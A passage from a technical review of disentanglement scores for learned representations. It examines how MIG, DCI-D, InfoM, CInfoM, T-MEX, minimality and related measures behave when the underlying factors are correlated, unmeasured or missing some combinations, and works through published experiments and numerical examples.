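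The other three scores are right about the rotated code, because each of its units is equally informative about A and B. A different mixture misleads two of them. Let A and B be continuous factors with a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Consider the units

z₁ = A − 0.8B and z₂ = B − 0.8A.

Each unit reacts to one factor almost as strongly as to the other, but has information about only one of them. The best prediction of A from B is 0.8B, so z₁ = A − 0.8B is what remains of A after subtracting that prediction. For jointly normal variables, this remainder is independent of B, so z₁ has no information about B. Likewise, z₂ has none about A. The information matrix is therefore diagonal, and the modularity score and InfoM are both exactly 1, higher than for units that copy A and B.

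DCI-D with a plain linear regression does detect this mixture. Recovering A takes both units in the ratio 1 to 0.8, so the shares in each row are 0.556 and 0.444, and DCI-D is 0.01. The regression estimates each unit's contribution with the other units included, whereas the information matrix relates one unit to one factor at a time.

### Varying dependence and mixing separately

Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on constructed codes in which they could adjust the dependence between factors separately from the mixing of factors in each unit. They started from four independent random numbers. Each factor was a weighted average of the four, with weight δ on its own number and the rest spread evenly over the others, and was then divided into five classes. The factors are independent when δ = 1. Each unit was a weighted average of the four factors, with weight α on its own factor, passed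 through a cosine to make the relation nonlinear. When α = 1, the code is perfect because each unit depends only on its own factor. They drew 5,000 samples for each setting.

At maximum dependence, no code, not even the perfect one, reached the highest value of FactorVAE, MIG, SAP or the modularity score. DCI-D and completeness hardly changed with δ. Only minimality and sufficiency, Almudévar and Ortega's own scores, behaved as they wanted throughout.

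The maximum is a poor place to judge a score, though. It occurs at δ = ¼, where all four weights are equal, so the four factors are the same average. Every unit is then a copy of every factor whatever α is, and the question of which factor a unit encodes has no answer. The settings between the two extremes provide better evidence, and the information-based scores should fall there for the reason already derived.

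Almudévar and Ortega also want the score for a code with fixed mixing to rise as the factors become more dependent, because more of what the unit encodes can then be attributed to its own factor. By this standard, the stability of DCI-D is a fault. The standard is open to dispute, because someone who wants to know whether changing B alone would change the unit's activity should prefer a score that stays the same when the mixing has not changed.

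In the experiment, MIG, SAP, DCI-D and completeness were below 1 even at α = 1 and δ = 1, where the code is perfect and the factors are independent, so correlation can't explain the shortfall. Exact computation gives 1 for MIG, DCI-D and completeness in this case, and the paper does not explain why the reported scores are lower.

SAP probably falls short of 1 because of how it is defined. With five equally likely classes, an uninformative unit still gives the right class one time in five, so the gap in accuracy can't exceed 0.8. DCI-D and completeness probably fall short because of the trained predictor. If just 1 percent of a unit's importance is spread evenly over the other three factors, its DCI-D falls from 1 to 0.95, because entropy rises steeply when a share first increases from zero.

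The MIG result is harder to explain. Almudévar and Ortega sorted each unit's activity into 20 bins, but this loses no information about a perfect unit if the bins have equal width, because its five possible activities then fall into five different bins. Sampling error is also too small to explain the result. With 5,000 samples and five classes, chance adds about 0.002 bits of apparent information to an unrelated unit, compared with a factor entropy of 2.32 bits. The remaining possible causes are the estimator and the code that computed MIG. Until someone finds the cause, the absolute values of the older scores in this experiment are less trustworthy than how they change with δ.

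The distortion also affects comparisons between models. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and introduced correlations between factors only during evaluation, so the encoders stayed the same. With independent factors, most scores ranked the encoders in roughly the same order as a test of how accurately one unit predicts a factor. As they added dependence between factors, that agreement fell sharply for the older scores. Scoring all the models on the same correlated dataset therefore does not cancel the error.

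### Holding the code fixed while the correlation changes

Joshi and colleagues require a score to depend on the code and not on the correlations among the factors. They mainly criticize the mean correlation coefficient. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors from data, 25 relied on this coefficient, nine on R² and only two on DCI.

The mean correlation coefficient is the average absolute correlation between factors and units when each factor is paired with a different unit so that the total is as large as possible. It is 1 when each unit is a scaled copy of a different factor. But if two factors are nearly the same variable, a unit that mixes them can correlate almost perfectly with the factor it is paired with, which raises the score even though the unit encodes both.

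Joshi and colleagues derive how large this effect is. Let A and B have equal variance and correlation ρ, and let the units be A + εB and εA + B, with ε between 0 and 1. Each matched correlation is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, each unit responds to the wrong factor half as strongly as to the right one. The mean correlation coefficient is then 0.894 for independent factors and 0.989 for ρ = 0.9. It approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1, and its lowest value, 0.866, is at ρ = −0.5. With ε = 1, both units are the same sum, A + B, so the code has lost the difference between the factors, but the mean correlation coefficient is still 0.975 at ρ = 0.9.

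Correlation between the factors does not inflate the score of every mixed code. As A and B become more correlated, the unit A − B becomes less correlated with both, because its two weights cancel. The coefficient for the rotated code of A + B and A − B therefore tends to one half rather than 1. But weights picked at random almost never cancel exactly, so one should normally expect inflated scores.

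Joshi and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of normally distributed factors, gave every pair of factors the same correlation ρ, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. They compared a code made of scaled copies of the factors with a code that mixed all the factors linearly without losing information. Neither code was trained, so any change in a score had to come from the factors. As ρ increased, the mean correlation coefficient of the mixed code rose towards that of the scaled copies, reaching 0.97. The two codes became harder to tell apart as the number of factors grew.

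MIG had the opposite problem. For the clean code with five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 at ρ = 0 to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.99, as expected from the two-factor example. MIG again fell short of 1 even with independent factors. Sampling error may explain more of this shortfall than of the earlier one, because the factors here are continuous and the sample is a fifth of the size. On the mixed code, InfoM followed the same pattern as DCI-D but was lower.

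DCI-D separated the clean code from the mixed one better than the mean correlation coefficient did, but Joshi and colleagues object that it fell almost to zero with even moderate mixing. With ten factors, this happened at every mixing level they tried except the lowest. They call this a false negative because a code that retains all the information scores about the same as one that retains none.

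It is doubtful that the mixing was moderate. It was controlled through the condition number of the mixing matrix, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. The matrix is built from two random rotations with a stretch in between, and a random rotation already makes every unit depend on every factor. The condition number measures only how uneven the stretch is, so a low value doesn't mean that each unit mostly encodes one factor. For a random rotation of ten factors, with the size of the regression weights as the importance, DCI-D averages roughly 0.1, so a value near zero is about right for these codes. It would be a false negative only if DCI-D were supposed to measure whether information has survived, which the informativeness score does instead.

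Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it did not change with ρ. R², which is also what InfoE reports for continuous factors, measures explicitness. It is close to 1 for both the clean code and the mixed one, since both contain everything needed to recover the factors. R² is therefore a sound way to test whether the factors are recoverable, but it can't show whether they are in separate units.

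### Networks trained on correlated data

The constructed codes show how correlation changes a score when the code stays the same. In practice, the network usually trains on the correlated data too, and the correlation can change what it learns. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) studies this second effect by training 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 learned from images alone. They used the same six varieties of VAE as Locatello and colleagues, with six settings per variety and five random seeds per setting, which gives 180 models for every combination of dataset and correlation strength.

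In each dataset, one pair of factors was correlated and the others were sampled independently. On Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated images of a coloured object in a room, one such pair was object size and azimuth (the viewing angle). The parameter σ sets how far the pair's values may deviate from a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, some combinations had practically no chance of occurring, so part of the effect may come from missing combinations rather than from the correlation itself.

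Träuble and colleagues prove that when factors are correlated, a standard VAE can match the data perfectly only if its units mix the factors. A standard VAE assumes that its units are independent. If each unit copied one of two correlated factors, the units would be correlated too, and a model that treated them as independent would generate too many unusual combinations, such as large feet on a short person.

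In strongly correlated data, one unit typically encoded the direction in which size and azimuth increase together, and another encoded the smaller variation at right angles to it. Apart from scale, these are the sum and difference of the two factors, the same rotated code that has a MIG of 0.8 in the two-factor example.

To measure this, Träuble and colleagues used a pairwise entanglement score:

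1. Train boosted decision trees to predict each factor from the units, and record the importance of every unit for every factor.
2. Link each unit to each factor, with the importance as the strength of the link.
3. Remove all links weaker than some threshold, and repeat this for different thresholds.
4. Take as the pair's score the highest threshold at which the remaining links still connect the two factors through shared units.

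If one unit is important for both factors, the connection survives a high threshold. If the factors have separate units, only weak links join them and the connection breaks early. The averages over 180 models were:

| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other Shapes3D pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
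| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Median of the other dSprites pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Median of the other MPI3D pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On all three datasets, the score for the correlated pair rises with the strength of the correlation, while the scores for the other pairs stay the same. The rise from 0.08 to 0.38 is by far the largest. On MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm images, the correlated pair scored 0.16 without any correlation and reached only 0.20. Two further pairs on Shapes3D, object colour with size and object colour with azimuth, scored 0.29 and 0.25 at the strongest correlation.

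The correlated data may also distort these scores, since they come from trained models, but this is unlikely to explain them fully. In another part of the study, Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, still drawn from correlated data. These models often reached a perfect DCI score whatever the strength of the correlation, and on Shapes3D their units aligned with size and azimuth. Models could therefore learn separate units from correlated data, and DCI-D could detect them.

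The usual scores barely reflected the mixed pair. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend with correlation strength in any of the overall scores, whether computed on correlated or independent samples. Even the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on Shapes3D at σ = 0.2 had two units that each mixed size and azimuth. The researchers attributed the scores' failure to show this partly to averaging over many factors.

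Shapes3D has six factors, so it is easy to calculate how much averaging can hide. Suppose four factors each have a perfect unit, the other two are completely mixed, with one unit encoding their sum and another their difference, and the researcher evaluates the code on independent samples.

| Score | Mixed pair alone | All six factors |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0 | 0.67 |
| InfoM | 0 | 0.80 |
| DCI-D | 0 | 0.87 |
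| Modularity score | 0 | 0.93 |

Completely mixing one pair of factors lowers DCI-D by only 0.13. Ordinary variation between training runs can be nearly as large. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D with a correlated pair of factors. Over five seeds, the standard error of the average DCI score ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. Leemann and colleagues warn that a small difference in DCI can reflect a substantial change in one pair, because the score covers all six factors and the models already encode most of them well.

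### Reconciling the results on DCI

Researchers in these studies variously judged DCI-D too stable, too harsh and too lenient. Most of the disagreement arises because they scored different codes and wanted the score to do different things.

Almudévar and Ortega, like Joshi and colleagues, found DCI-D relatively insensitive to correlation, but they judge this by opposite standards. Almudévar and Ortega want a mixed code's score to rise with dependence, while Joshi and colleagues want it to stay the same. The second standard is better for testing whether each unit depends on a single factor. The harsh scores that Joshi and colleagues report are mainly correct, because the units in those codes mixed everything. The lenient scores that Träuble and colleagues report come from averaging, since the importance table behind DCI-D revealed the mixed pair when they examined that pair alone.

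How well DCI-D resists correlation still depends partly on the predictor. Joshi and colleagues show this with a case where one factor is the cube of another. A perfect code has a unit for each factor, but a tree-based predictor can recover either factor equally well from either unit, so it spreads the importance over both and DCI-D falls below 1. More data doesn't remove this drop. A linear regression puts all its weight on the unit that copies the factor exactly, so DCI-D is 1. The random forest in the two-factor example spreads importance for a similar reason, although the factors there are only correlated. A published DCI-D value is therefore hard to judge without the predictor's type and settings.

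### Which readings to distrust

On correlated data, a low MIG, modularity score or InfoM is not evidence that the units are mixed. A simple check is to compute the same score with the factors themselves in place of the units. In the two-factor example this gives a MIG of 0.469, so a trained code with a MIG of 0.45 scores close to what perfect copies of the factors would get. A trained code with a MIG of 0.8 scores well above that, which is a reason to look for units that encode sums and differences.

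High values of these scores deserve as much suspicion as low ones. The same is true of a mean correlation coefficient near 1, which provides very little information when the factors are strongly correlated. Scores from two datasets also do not measure the same thing if the factors are more correlated in one than in the other, even when the network is identical.

DCI-D is the most dependable of the older scores when factors are correlated, if the predictor can use all the units at every step and a linear and a tree-based predictor give similar scores. If the two disagree, a low score may come from the predictor rather than the units. The average can be high even when one pair of factors is badly mixed. The correlated factors are the most likely to be that pair, so their rows in the importance table need to be checked separately.

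## Choosing a score that allows for correlation

DCI-D often handles correlated factors, but only as a side effect of how its predictor works. Researchers can also deal with the correlation directly, by making the factors independent in the data or by changing the formula. Most of these methods give a perfect score to a perfect code, but they score mixed units differently.

### Removing the correlation from the data

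The simplest method is to compute the usual scores on data with independent factors. Researchers who generate their own images can draw a new sample for the evaluation, as Träuble and colleagues did. With a fixed recording, they have to reweight the examples they already have:

1. Count how often each combination of factor values occurs.
2. Choose a target distribution in which the factors are independent, such as an equal share for every combination.
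3. Give each example the weight q/p, where q is the target share of its combination and p is that combination's share of the data.
4. Build the information matrix from the weighted counts, and compute any score from it.

In the two-factor example, each data point gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 if A and B agree and 0.25/0.05 = 5 if they disagree. With these weights, A and B behave like independent fair coins. Each unit of the perfect code then has 1 bit of information about its own factor and 0 about the other, so the code's MIG, modularity score and InfoM are all 1. The rotated code's MIG drops from 0.8 back to 0. Reweighting also shows that the units A − 0.8B and B − 0.8A mix the two factors, as their InfoM falls from 1 to 0.31.

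The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted examples now determine much of the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the two-factor example, the weights for 1,000 examples sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,778, so the weighted sample is equivalent to about 360 unweighted examples. This is better than discarding examples until all four combinations are equally common, which would leave 200. If the factors agreed 99 percent of the time, 1,000 weighted examples would be equivalent to only 40 unweighted ones.

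Reweighting quickly becomes impractical with more factors. Ten binary factors have 1,024 combinations, so a recording of 1,000 examples must miss some of them, and reweighting can't supply the missing ones. With continuous factors, the weights can vary too much. If A and B are jointly normal and we reweight the examples to make them independent normal factors with the same variances, the weights have infinite variance once the original correlation reaches 0.5. A few extreme examples can then dominate the result even in a very large sample.

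Independent data also doesn't help with units that respond only to an interaction. The unit that is 1 when A and B differ has only zeros in its row of the reweighted matrix.

### Conditioning on the other factors

CInfoM, short for conditional information-theoretic modularity, leaves the data alone and changes the information matrix. Dorrell and colleagues introduced it as an extension of InfoM that conditions on all the other factors. The calculation has four steps:

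1. Estimate the information that unit z has about all the factors together, then the information it has about all of them except sᵢ. The difference is the conditional information, I(z; sᵢ | all other factors).
2. Divide it by H(sᵢ | all other factors), the uncertainty about sᵢ that the other factors leave. The result, Cᵢ, lies between 0 and 1.
3. For each unit, divide its largest Cᵢ by the sum of its Cᵢ.
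4. Average these shares over the units to get r, and rescale as for InfoM:

CInfoM = (r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

In the two-factor example, knowing B leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A. A unit that copies A removes all of it, so its entry for A is 0.469/0.469 = 1, and its entry for B is 0. The perfect code therefore gets a CInfoM of 1. The units A + B and A − B each have two entries of 1 and score 0, because each unit determines either factor once the other factor is known. The unit that is 1 when A and B differ also scores 0, so CInfoM detects the interaction that reweighting misses.

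Some networks compute their output as a weighted sum of their units, so they can't use information that requires a nonlinear readout. For these networks, Dorrell and colleagues use a linear version of the score. It replaces each entropy with the lowest loss a linear predictor can reach, and the other steps stay the same.

One drawback is that step 2 can divide by a small number. If A and B agree 99 percent of the time, knowing B leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about A, so an error of 0.01 bits in the estimate shifts the entry by 0.12. If the other factors determine A completely, the entry is 0/0. The estimate also has to treat all the factors jointly, which is one reason Dorrell and colleagues restrict the score to discrete factors.

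Another drawback is that information measures don't depend on the size of a unit's response. For example, the four possible values of a noise-free unit with activity A + 0.01B reveal both factors exactly, so its CInfoM is 0, even though B changes its activity by only a hundredth as much as A does. InfoM has the same problem on independent data. In real recordings, noise usually hides such small differences and brings the score closer to 1.

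### Testing each unit for unwanted dependence

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, also condition on the other factors but use a statistical test. Their score is called T-MEX, for test-based measurement exclusivity. The researcher first states which factors each unit should encode, and the score counts how often the data contradict this:

1. Draw up a table V with a 1 where a unit should depend on a factor and a 0 everywhere else.
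2. For every unit and factor, test the hypothesis that the unit is independent of the factor, given all the other factors.
3. Draw up a second table with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ. This count is T-MEX, so lower is better.

Even a perfect code won't always score 0, because tests make mistakes. Let α be the rate of false alarms and β the power, which is the chance of detecting a real dependence. Yao and colleagues show that if the code matches V, and each test uses its own independent sample, then on average

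T-MEX ≤ α × (number of 0s in V) + (1 − β) × (number of 1s in V).

With two units, two factors, α = 0.05 and perfect power, the limit is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. With ten units and ten factors, V has 90 zeros and the limit is 4.5, so counts from tables of different sizes are not comparable. Researchers usually run all the tests on one sample. In that case, Yao and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni–Holm correction, which makes each test stricter to limit the chance of any false alarm, but stricter tests miss more real dependences.

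Yao and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with five causally related variables. The goal was to estimate the effect of the fourth variable on the fifth, which required adjusting for the first because it influenced both. The first three variables were observed only through an invertible neural network, and a trained model had to recover the first in a single unit. They compared a well-trained model, a poorly trained one, and a version of the well-trained model in which they had deliberately mixed the second and third variables into that unit. The averages below come from 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

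| Model | T-MEX | R², variable 1 | R², variable 2 | R², variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

The clean unit predicts variable 2 better than the deliberately mixed unit, with an R² of 0.752 against 0.542. The correlation alone makes variable 2 predictable, so R² can't show which unit depends on it. T-MEX identified both unwanted variables in the mixed unit in all 50 datasets. In the clean unit, it flagged 0.12 unwanted variables on average, close to the 0.10 expected from false alarms alone at α = 0.05. T-MEX also tracked the error in the estimated effect, while R² did not.

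In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues used videos of groups of three ants, some of which had been randomly exposed to a pathogen. Models classified whether an ant was grooming in each frame, and the researchers used these classifications to estimate how exposure affected grooming. T-MEX tests whether a model's output still depends on exposure once the true behaviour is known. If it does, the model may misclassify exposed and unexposed ants differently, which biases the estimate. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models and analysed those that were more than 80 percent accurate. Models with a T-MEX of 0 had significantly smaller errors in the estimated effect than models with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). With so many models, even a modest difference can be significant, so the p-value is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

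An advantage of T-MEX is that the sample can be biased, as long as the bias preserves the conditional independence between units and factors. CInfoM relies on the same kind of independence, so entries that should be 0 stay 0 in such a sample, although the other entries can change.

The main weakness of T-MEX is that it relies on a yes-or-no test, which does not measure how mixed a unit is. With enough data, the test will detect even a trivial dependence on a second factor, but with too little it will miss the dependence even in a mixed unit. Strong correlation makes such misses more likely because it leaves few examples in which B changes while A stays the same, and only those examples can show that a unit depends on B. A T-MEX of 0 is therefore convincing only if the same test, on the same amount of data, detects a deliberately mixed unit.

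Joshi and colleagues included T-MEX in their tests on constructed codes. Its score for the clean code stayed flat as the correlation between factors rose. They report this score as near 1, so they must have reversed the scale that Yao and colleagues define, on which a perfect code scores near 0. Their calculation returned no value when there were only two factors or the sample was very small. They rate T-MEX as only partly robust to correlation. None of the 62 papers in their review had used it.

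### Minimality and sufficiency

The scores that Almudévar and Ortega propose don't condition on the other factors at all. Minimality is the share of a unit's information that concerns its best factor. Sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best unit holds:

minimality of unit z = maxᵢ I(z;sᵢ) / H(z)

sufficiency for factor s = maxⱼ I(zⱼ;s) / H(s)

The overall scores are the average minimality over all units and the average sufficiency over all factors. To compute them, Almudévar and Ortega sort each unit's activity into bins, count how often each bin occurs with each factor value, and take the largest entry in each row and column. The formulas assume that the input determines both the factors and the units' binned activities. Without that assumption, the denominators are the information that the unit or factor shares with the input.

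A perfect code scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency, whatever the correlation. The copy of A has 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of information about A, and its 0.531 bits about B don't enter the formula. Unlike MIG, InfoM and the modularity score, these scores never compare a large entry with smaller ones.

Minimality also falls when a unit encodes things that are not on the list of factors, which Almudévar and Ortega call nuisances. When they added increasing amounts of random variation to the units of a perfect code with independent factors, minimality was the only score that fell among those they compared. Minimality is therefore stricter than a test of modularity over the listed factors. For example, a unit that encodes both A and an unlisted coin has a minimality of 0.5 but a CInfoM of 1.

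Sufficiency combines explicitness with a loose form of compactness, since one unit has to hold everything about the factor but other units may repeat it. It is MIG without the subtraction, so it fails to detect duplicated and rotated codes. The single unit A + 2B has a sufficiency of 1 for both factors. For the rotated code, sufficiency is 0.5 when the factors are independent and 0.9 when they agree 90% of the time.

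Almudévar and Ortega checked both scores against practical tests on their 36 trained encoders per dataset. They varied the dependence by correlating one, two or three pairs of factors, and by making one factor depend on all the others. For the first test, they trained a random forest on 1,000 examples to predict a factor from a single unit. Sufficiency had the strongest rank correlation with accuracy when the factors were independent, and unlike the older scores it stayed stable as dependence increased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sufficiency measures how much the best single unit reveals about a factor, which is almost what the accuracy test measures.

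The second test used the interventional robustness score (IRS), which is 1 for a unit that changes when its own factor changes but not when any other factor does. Minimality had a strong positive rank correlation with the IRS on all three datasets and at every level of dependence. Most other scores correlated weakly or negatively with the IRS, including when the factors were independent. This is better evidence because the IRS, unlike minimality, measures a response to interventions.

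Even if minimality ranks encoders well, a high score doesn't prove robustness. If A and B agree 99 percent of the time, a unit that encodes both has a minimality of 0.925, yet its activity changes whenever B alone changes.

Both scores are fast to compute, and they took less time than MIG and the modularity score in Almudévar and Ortega's timings. The time for DCI grew faster than the number of factors. The binning can matter, though, because noise spreads a unit's activity over more bins, which raises its entropy and lowers its minimality. If a unit encodes a binary factor perfectly but noise spreads its activity evenly over 20 bins, its minimality is 1/4.32 = 0.23. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins made little difference on their constructed codes, but the codes in their experiment on dependent factors had no such noise.

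### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition splits the information that several variables hold about another variable into separate parts. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, apply it to one factor, one unit and the rest of the code. They distinguish three kinds of information about the factor:

- unique information, which the unit has and the rest of the code lacks, or the reverse
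- redundant information, which both have
- complementary information, which appears only when someone combines the two

Researchers have not agreed on exact definitions of these quantities, so Tokui and Sato calculate upper and lower limits that hold under any of them. Their score, UniBound, uses the lower limit on a unit's unique information:

UniBound = (1/K) Σₛ maxⱼ [I(zⱼ;s) − I(rest of the code;s)]₊ / H(s)

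The subscript + means that negative differences count as 0. MIG compares the best unit with the second-best unit, whereas UniBound compares it with all the other units together. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins, coded as 0 or 1, and a code has four units, A, B, A + B and A − B. The best unit for A carries 1 bit of information about it and the second-best carries 0.5 bits, so MIG is 0.5. But B, A + B and A − B together determine A, so UniBound is 0. UniBound can therefore detect when the other units together duplicate a unit's information, even if none of them holds all of it alone.

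UniBound measures compactness, as MIG does, and does not solve the problem of correlated factors. For the perfect code in the two-factor example, it gives 1 − 0.531 = 0.469, the same as MIG. With more than two factors it can be lower than MIG, because several correlated units together predict a factor better than any one of them alone.

The same limits would be more useful for measuring modularity if researchers applied them the other way round, to split one unit's information among the factors. For the copy of A in the two-factor example, the limits coincide, with 0.469 bits assigned to A alone, 0.531 bits to the overlap between A and B, and none to B alone. This result agrees with CInfoM and also shows how much of the unit's information is ambiguous.

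### Why the scores disagree about mixed units

The table below compares these methods on three units. The first copies A, and the second is A + 2B, which encodes both factors exactly. The third equals A in 80 percent of examples and B in the other 20 percent, depending on some unlisted feature of the input. For T-MEX, we assume that the researcher expects each unit to encode only A and has enough data to detect any dependence.

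| Unit | A and B agree | InfoM, reweighted | CInfoM | Minimality | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies A | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + 2B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A + 2B | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.681 | 1 |
| usually A, sometimes B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1 |
| usually A, sometimes B | 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1 |

Minimality rises with the correlation for both mixed units. For A + 2B, the unit always has 1 bit about A, but its total entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.469 because B adds less once A is known. Almudévar and Ortega want this rise, since A then accounts for a larger share of what the unit encodes. The third unit supports their argument. It gives the right value of A in 90 percent of examples when the factors are independent and in 98 percent when they agree nine times in ten, so it is a better substitute for A on the correlated data.

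Joshi and colleagues require the score to stay the same as the correlation changes, because the code hasn't changed. If a score rises with the correlation, a researcher can't tell whether a model has learned to separate the factors or was merely evaluated on data in which they rarely differ. The third unit also supports this argument, since it follows B in one example out of five whatever the correlation. Reweighting meets this requirement exactly for the three units. CInfoM meets it only approximately for the third, because correlation changes how much a noisy response reveals about each factor.

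The right standard depends on what the researcher will do with the unit. Minimality and sufficiency are appropriate for prediction or compression on data with the same correlations, because information about B that A already provides does little harm there. The score should not reward the correlation if the researcher wants to change A without changing B, delete the unit, or use the model where the correlation is different. An unwanted dependence that matters in one example out of ten may matter in half of them if the data change.

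For these purposes, CInfoM is the best general choice when the factors are discrete and the recording is large enough. Reweighting is easier to explain and works with any existing score, but it suits only small sets of moderately correlated factors. T-MEX can then show whether a particular unwanted dependence is detectable. Minimality is still useful because it is the only one of these scores affected by information outside the list of factors.

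### Factors missing from the analysis

Reweighting, CInfoM and T-MEX can correct only for factors that the researcher has measured. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal moving around a three-by-three grid whose edges wrapped round. A recurrent network, which updates its units at each step, had to output the positions of three objects relative to the animal. After the start, it received only the direction of each move. When the researchers analysed the simulation as if there were only two objects, units that encoded the third looked mixed because its position was an unmeasured factor.

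In some rooms the objects' positions were random. In the rest, the objects formed a diagonal line, with the first object one step north-east of the second, and the second object one step north-east of the third. The positions were therefore correlated, but every combination could occur.

A unit that encodes only the third object's position can look fully mixed if the analysis includes only the first two objects. Dorrell and colleagues give the share of random rooms as a half in one place and 0.8 in another, and this calculation uses 0.8. If the second object's position is known, an ideal unit that encodes the third object's position exactly removes about 9 percent of the remaining uncertainty about the first. The percentage is the same for the second object when the first is known. Both amounts are small, but CInfoM depends only on their relative size, so this perfectly modular unit gets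 a score of 0. With enough data, T-MEX would also report that the unit depends on both objects.

This matters for neuroscience because experimenters never know every variable an animal tracks. A 2017 study by Hardcastle and colleagues found neurons in the entorhinal cortex, the brain area with grid cells, that responded to mixtures of position, heading direction and speed. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons may encode a single unmeasured variable correlated with the measured ones. They don't claim this explains all mixed neurons, and they cite clear evidence that neurons tuned to both position and velocity are truly mixed.

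A missing factor can also make a mixed unit look modular. If a unit encodes A and an unlisted factor that is independent of A and B, its CInfoM is 1 and T-MEX detects no error. A missing factor can therefore make the score too low or too high, depending on how it relates to the listed factors.

The data can give some warning that the list of factors is incomplete. The first step of CInfoM estimates how much information a unit has about all the listed factors together, and dividing this by the unit's entropy gives the share of its activity that the list explains. The first two objects explain only 14 percent of the activity of the ideal unit that encodes the third object, but they would explain 100 percent for a noise-free unit that really mixed them. A low share can also come from noise, so the next step would be to show the network the same input several times. If the unexplained activity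 is the same each time, it is driven by something in the input that is not on the list.

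## Checking for combinations of factors that never occur

CInfoM and the other corrections for correlation all rely on examples in which one factor changes while the others stay the same. If some combination of factors never occurs, some of these examples don't exist, and changing the formula can't make up for their absence.

### One empty cell

Let A and B be binary factors. The combinations (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely, and (1,1) never occurs. One unit copies A, and another computes "A and not B".

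| A | B | Probability | Copy of A | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The units differ only in the bottom row, where there are no data. They give the same output on every recorded example, so any score computed from those examples must be the same for both.

Both units have a CInfoM of 1. When B is 1, A must be 0. When B is 0, which happens in two thirds of examples, A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing B therefore leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about A. Knowing either unit's activity as well removes all of it, so the unit's entry for A is (2/3)/(2/3) = 1. Knowing A also determines either unit's activity, which therefore adds no information about B, so the entry for B is 0. The largest entry makes up the unit's whole row, which gives (1 − ½)/(1 − ½) = 1.

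If the fourth combination also occurs and all four are equally likely, knowing B leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about A. The unit that computes "A and not B" reveals A when B is 0 but gives no information about A when B is 1, so it removes half a bit on average, and its entry for A is 0.5. It also reveals B only when A is 1, so its entry for B is 0.5. Each entry is half the total, so CInfoM is (½ − ½)/½ = 0. The copy of A still scores 1.

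A few examples of the missing combination do not bring the score down to 0 at once, because CInfoM weights each combination by how often it occurs. If the other three stay equally likely, the scores for "A and not B" are:

| Probability of (1,1) | CInfoM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0 |

Reweighting can correct for a rare cell but not an empty one. If (1,1) makes up 1 percent of 1,000 examples, weighting the four cells equally gives the correct score of 0, but reduces the effective sample size to about 147.

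Empty cells can cause CInfoM to miss a dependence, but not to show one that doesn't exist. If a noise-free unit depends only on A, it gives no further information about B once A is known, whichever combinations occur. So a CInfoM well below 1 is still evidence of mixing, as long as the list of factors is complete and the estimate is accurate.

### Factors that the others determine

If so many combinations are missing that one factor is a function of the others, then H(sᵢ | all other factors) is 0 for that factor, and its entry in CInfoM is 0/0.

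In the electrical circuit of Joshi and colleagues, each of the four factors is a function of the other three, so CInfoM is undefined for all four.

Missing combinations can be harder to notice when there are three factors. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let C be 1 when they differ. Every pair of factors is independent, with all four combinations equally common, but only four of the eight triples occur, and any two factors determine the third. The older scores are still defined here. A code that copies all three factors has a perfect MIG, modularity score and InfoM, because each unit carries 1 bit about its own factor and none about either of the others. But a unit that computes "B and C differ" has the same activity as a copy of A, so the scores are perfect whichever of the two the network contains.

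Joshi and colleagues tested how the older scores treat such constraints by taking ten factors and keeping perfect copies of only some of them. They compared three cases:

- All ten factors are independent, so every omission loses information.
- One factor is the cube of another, so omitting it loses nothing.
- One factor is a function of two others, so omitting it again loses nothing.

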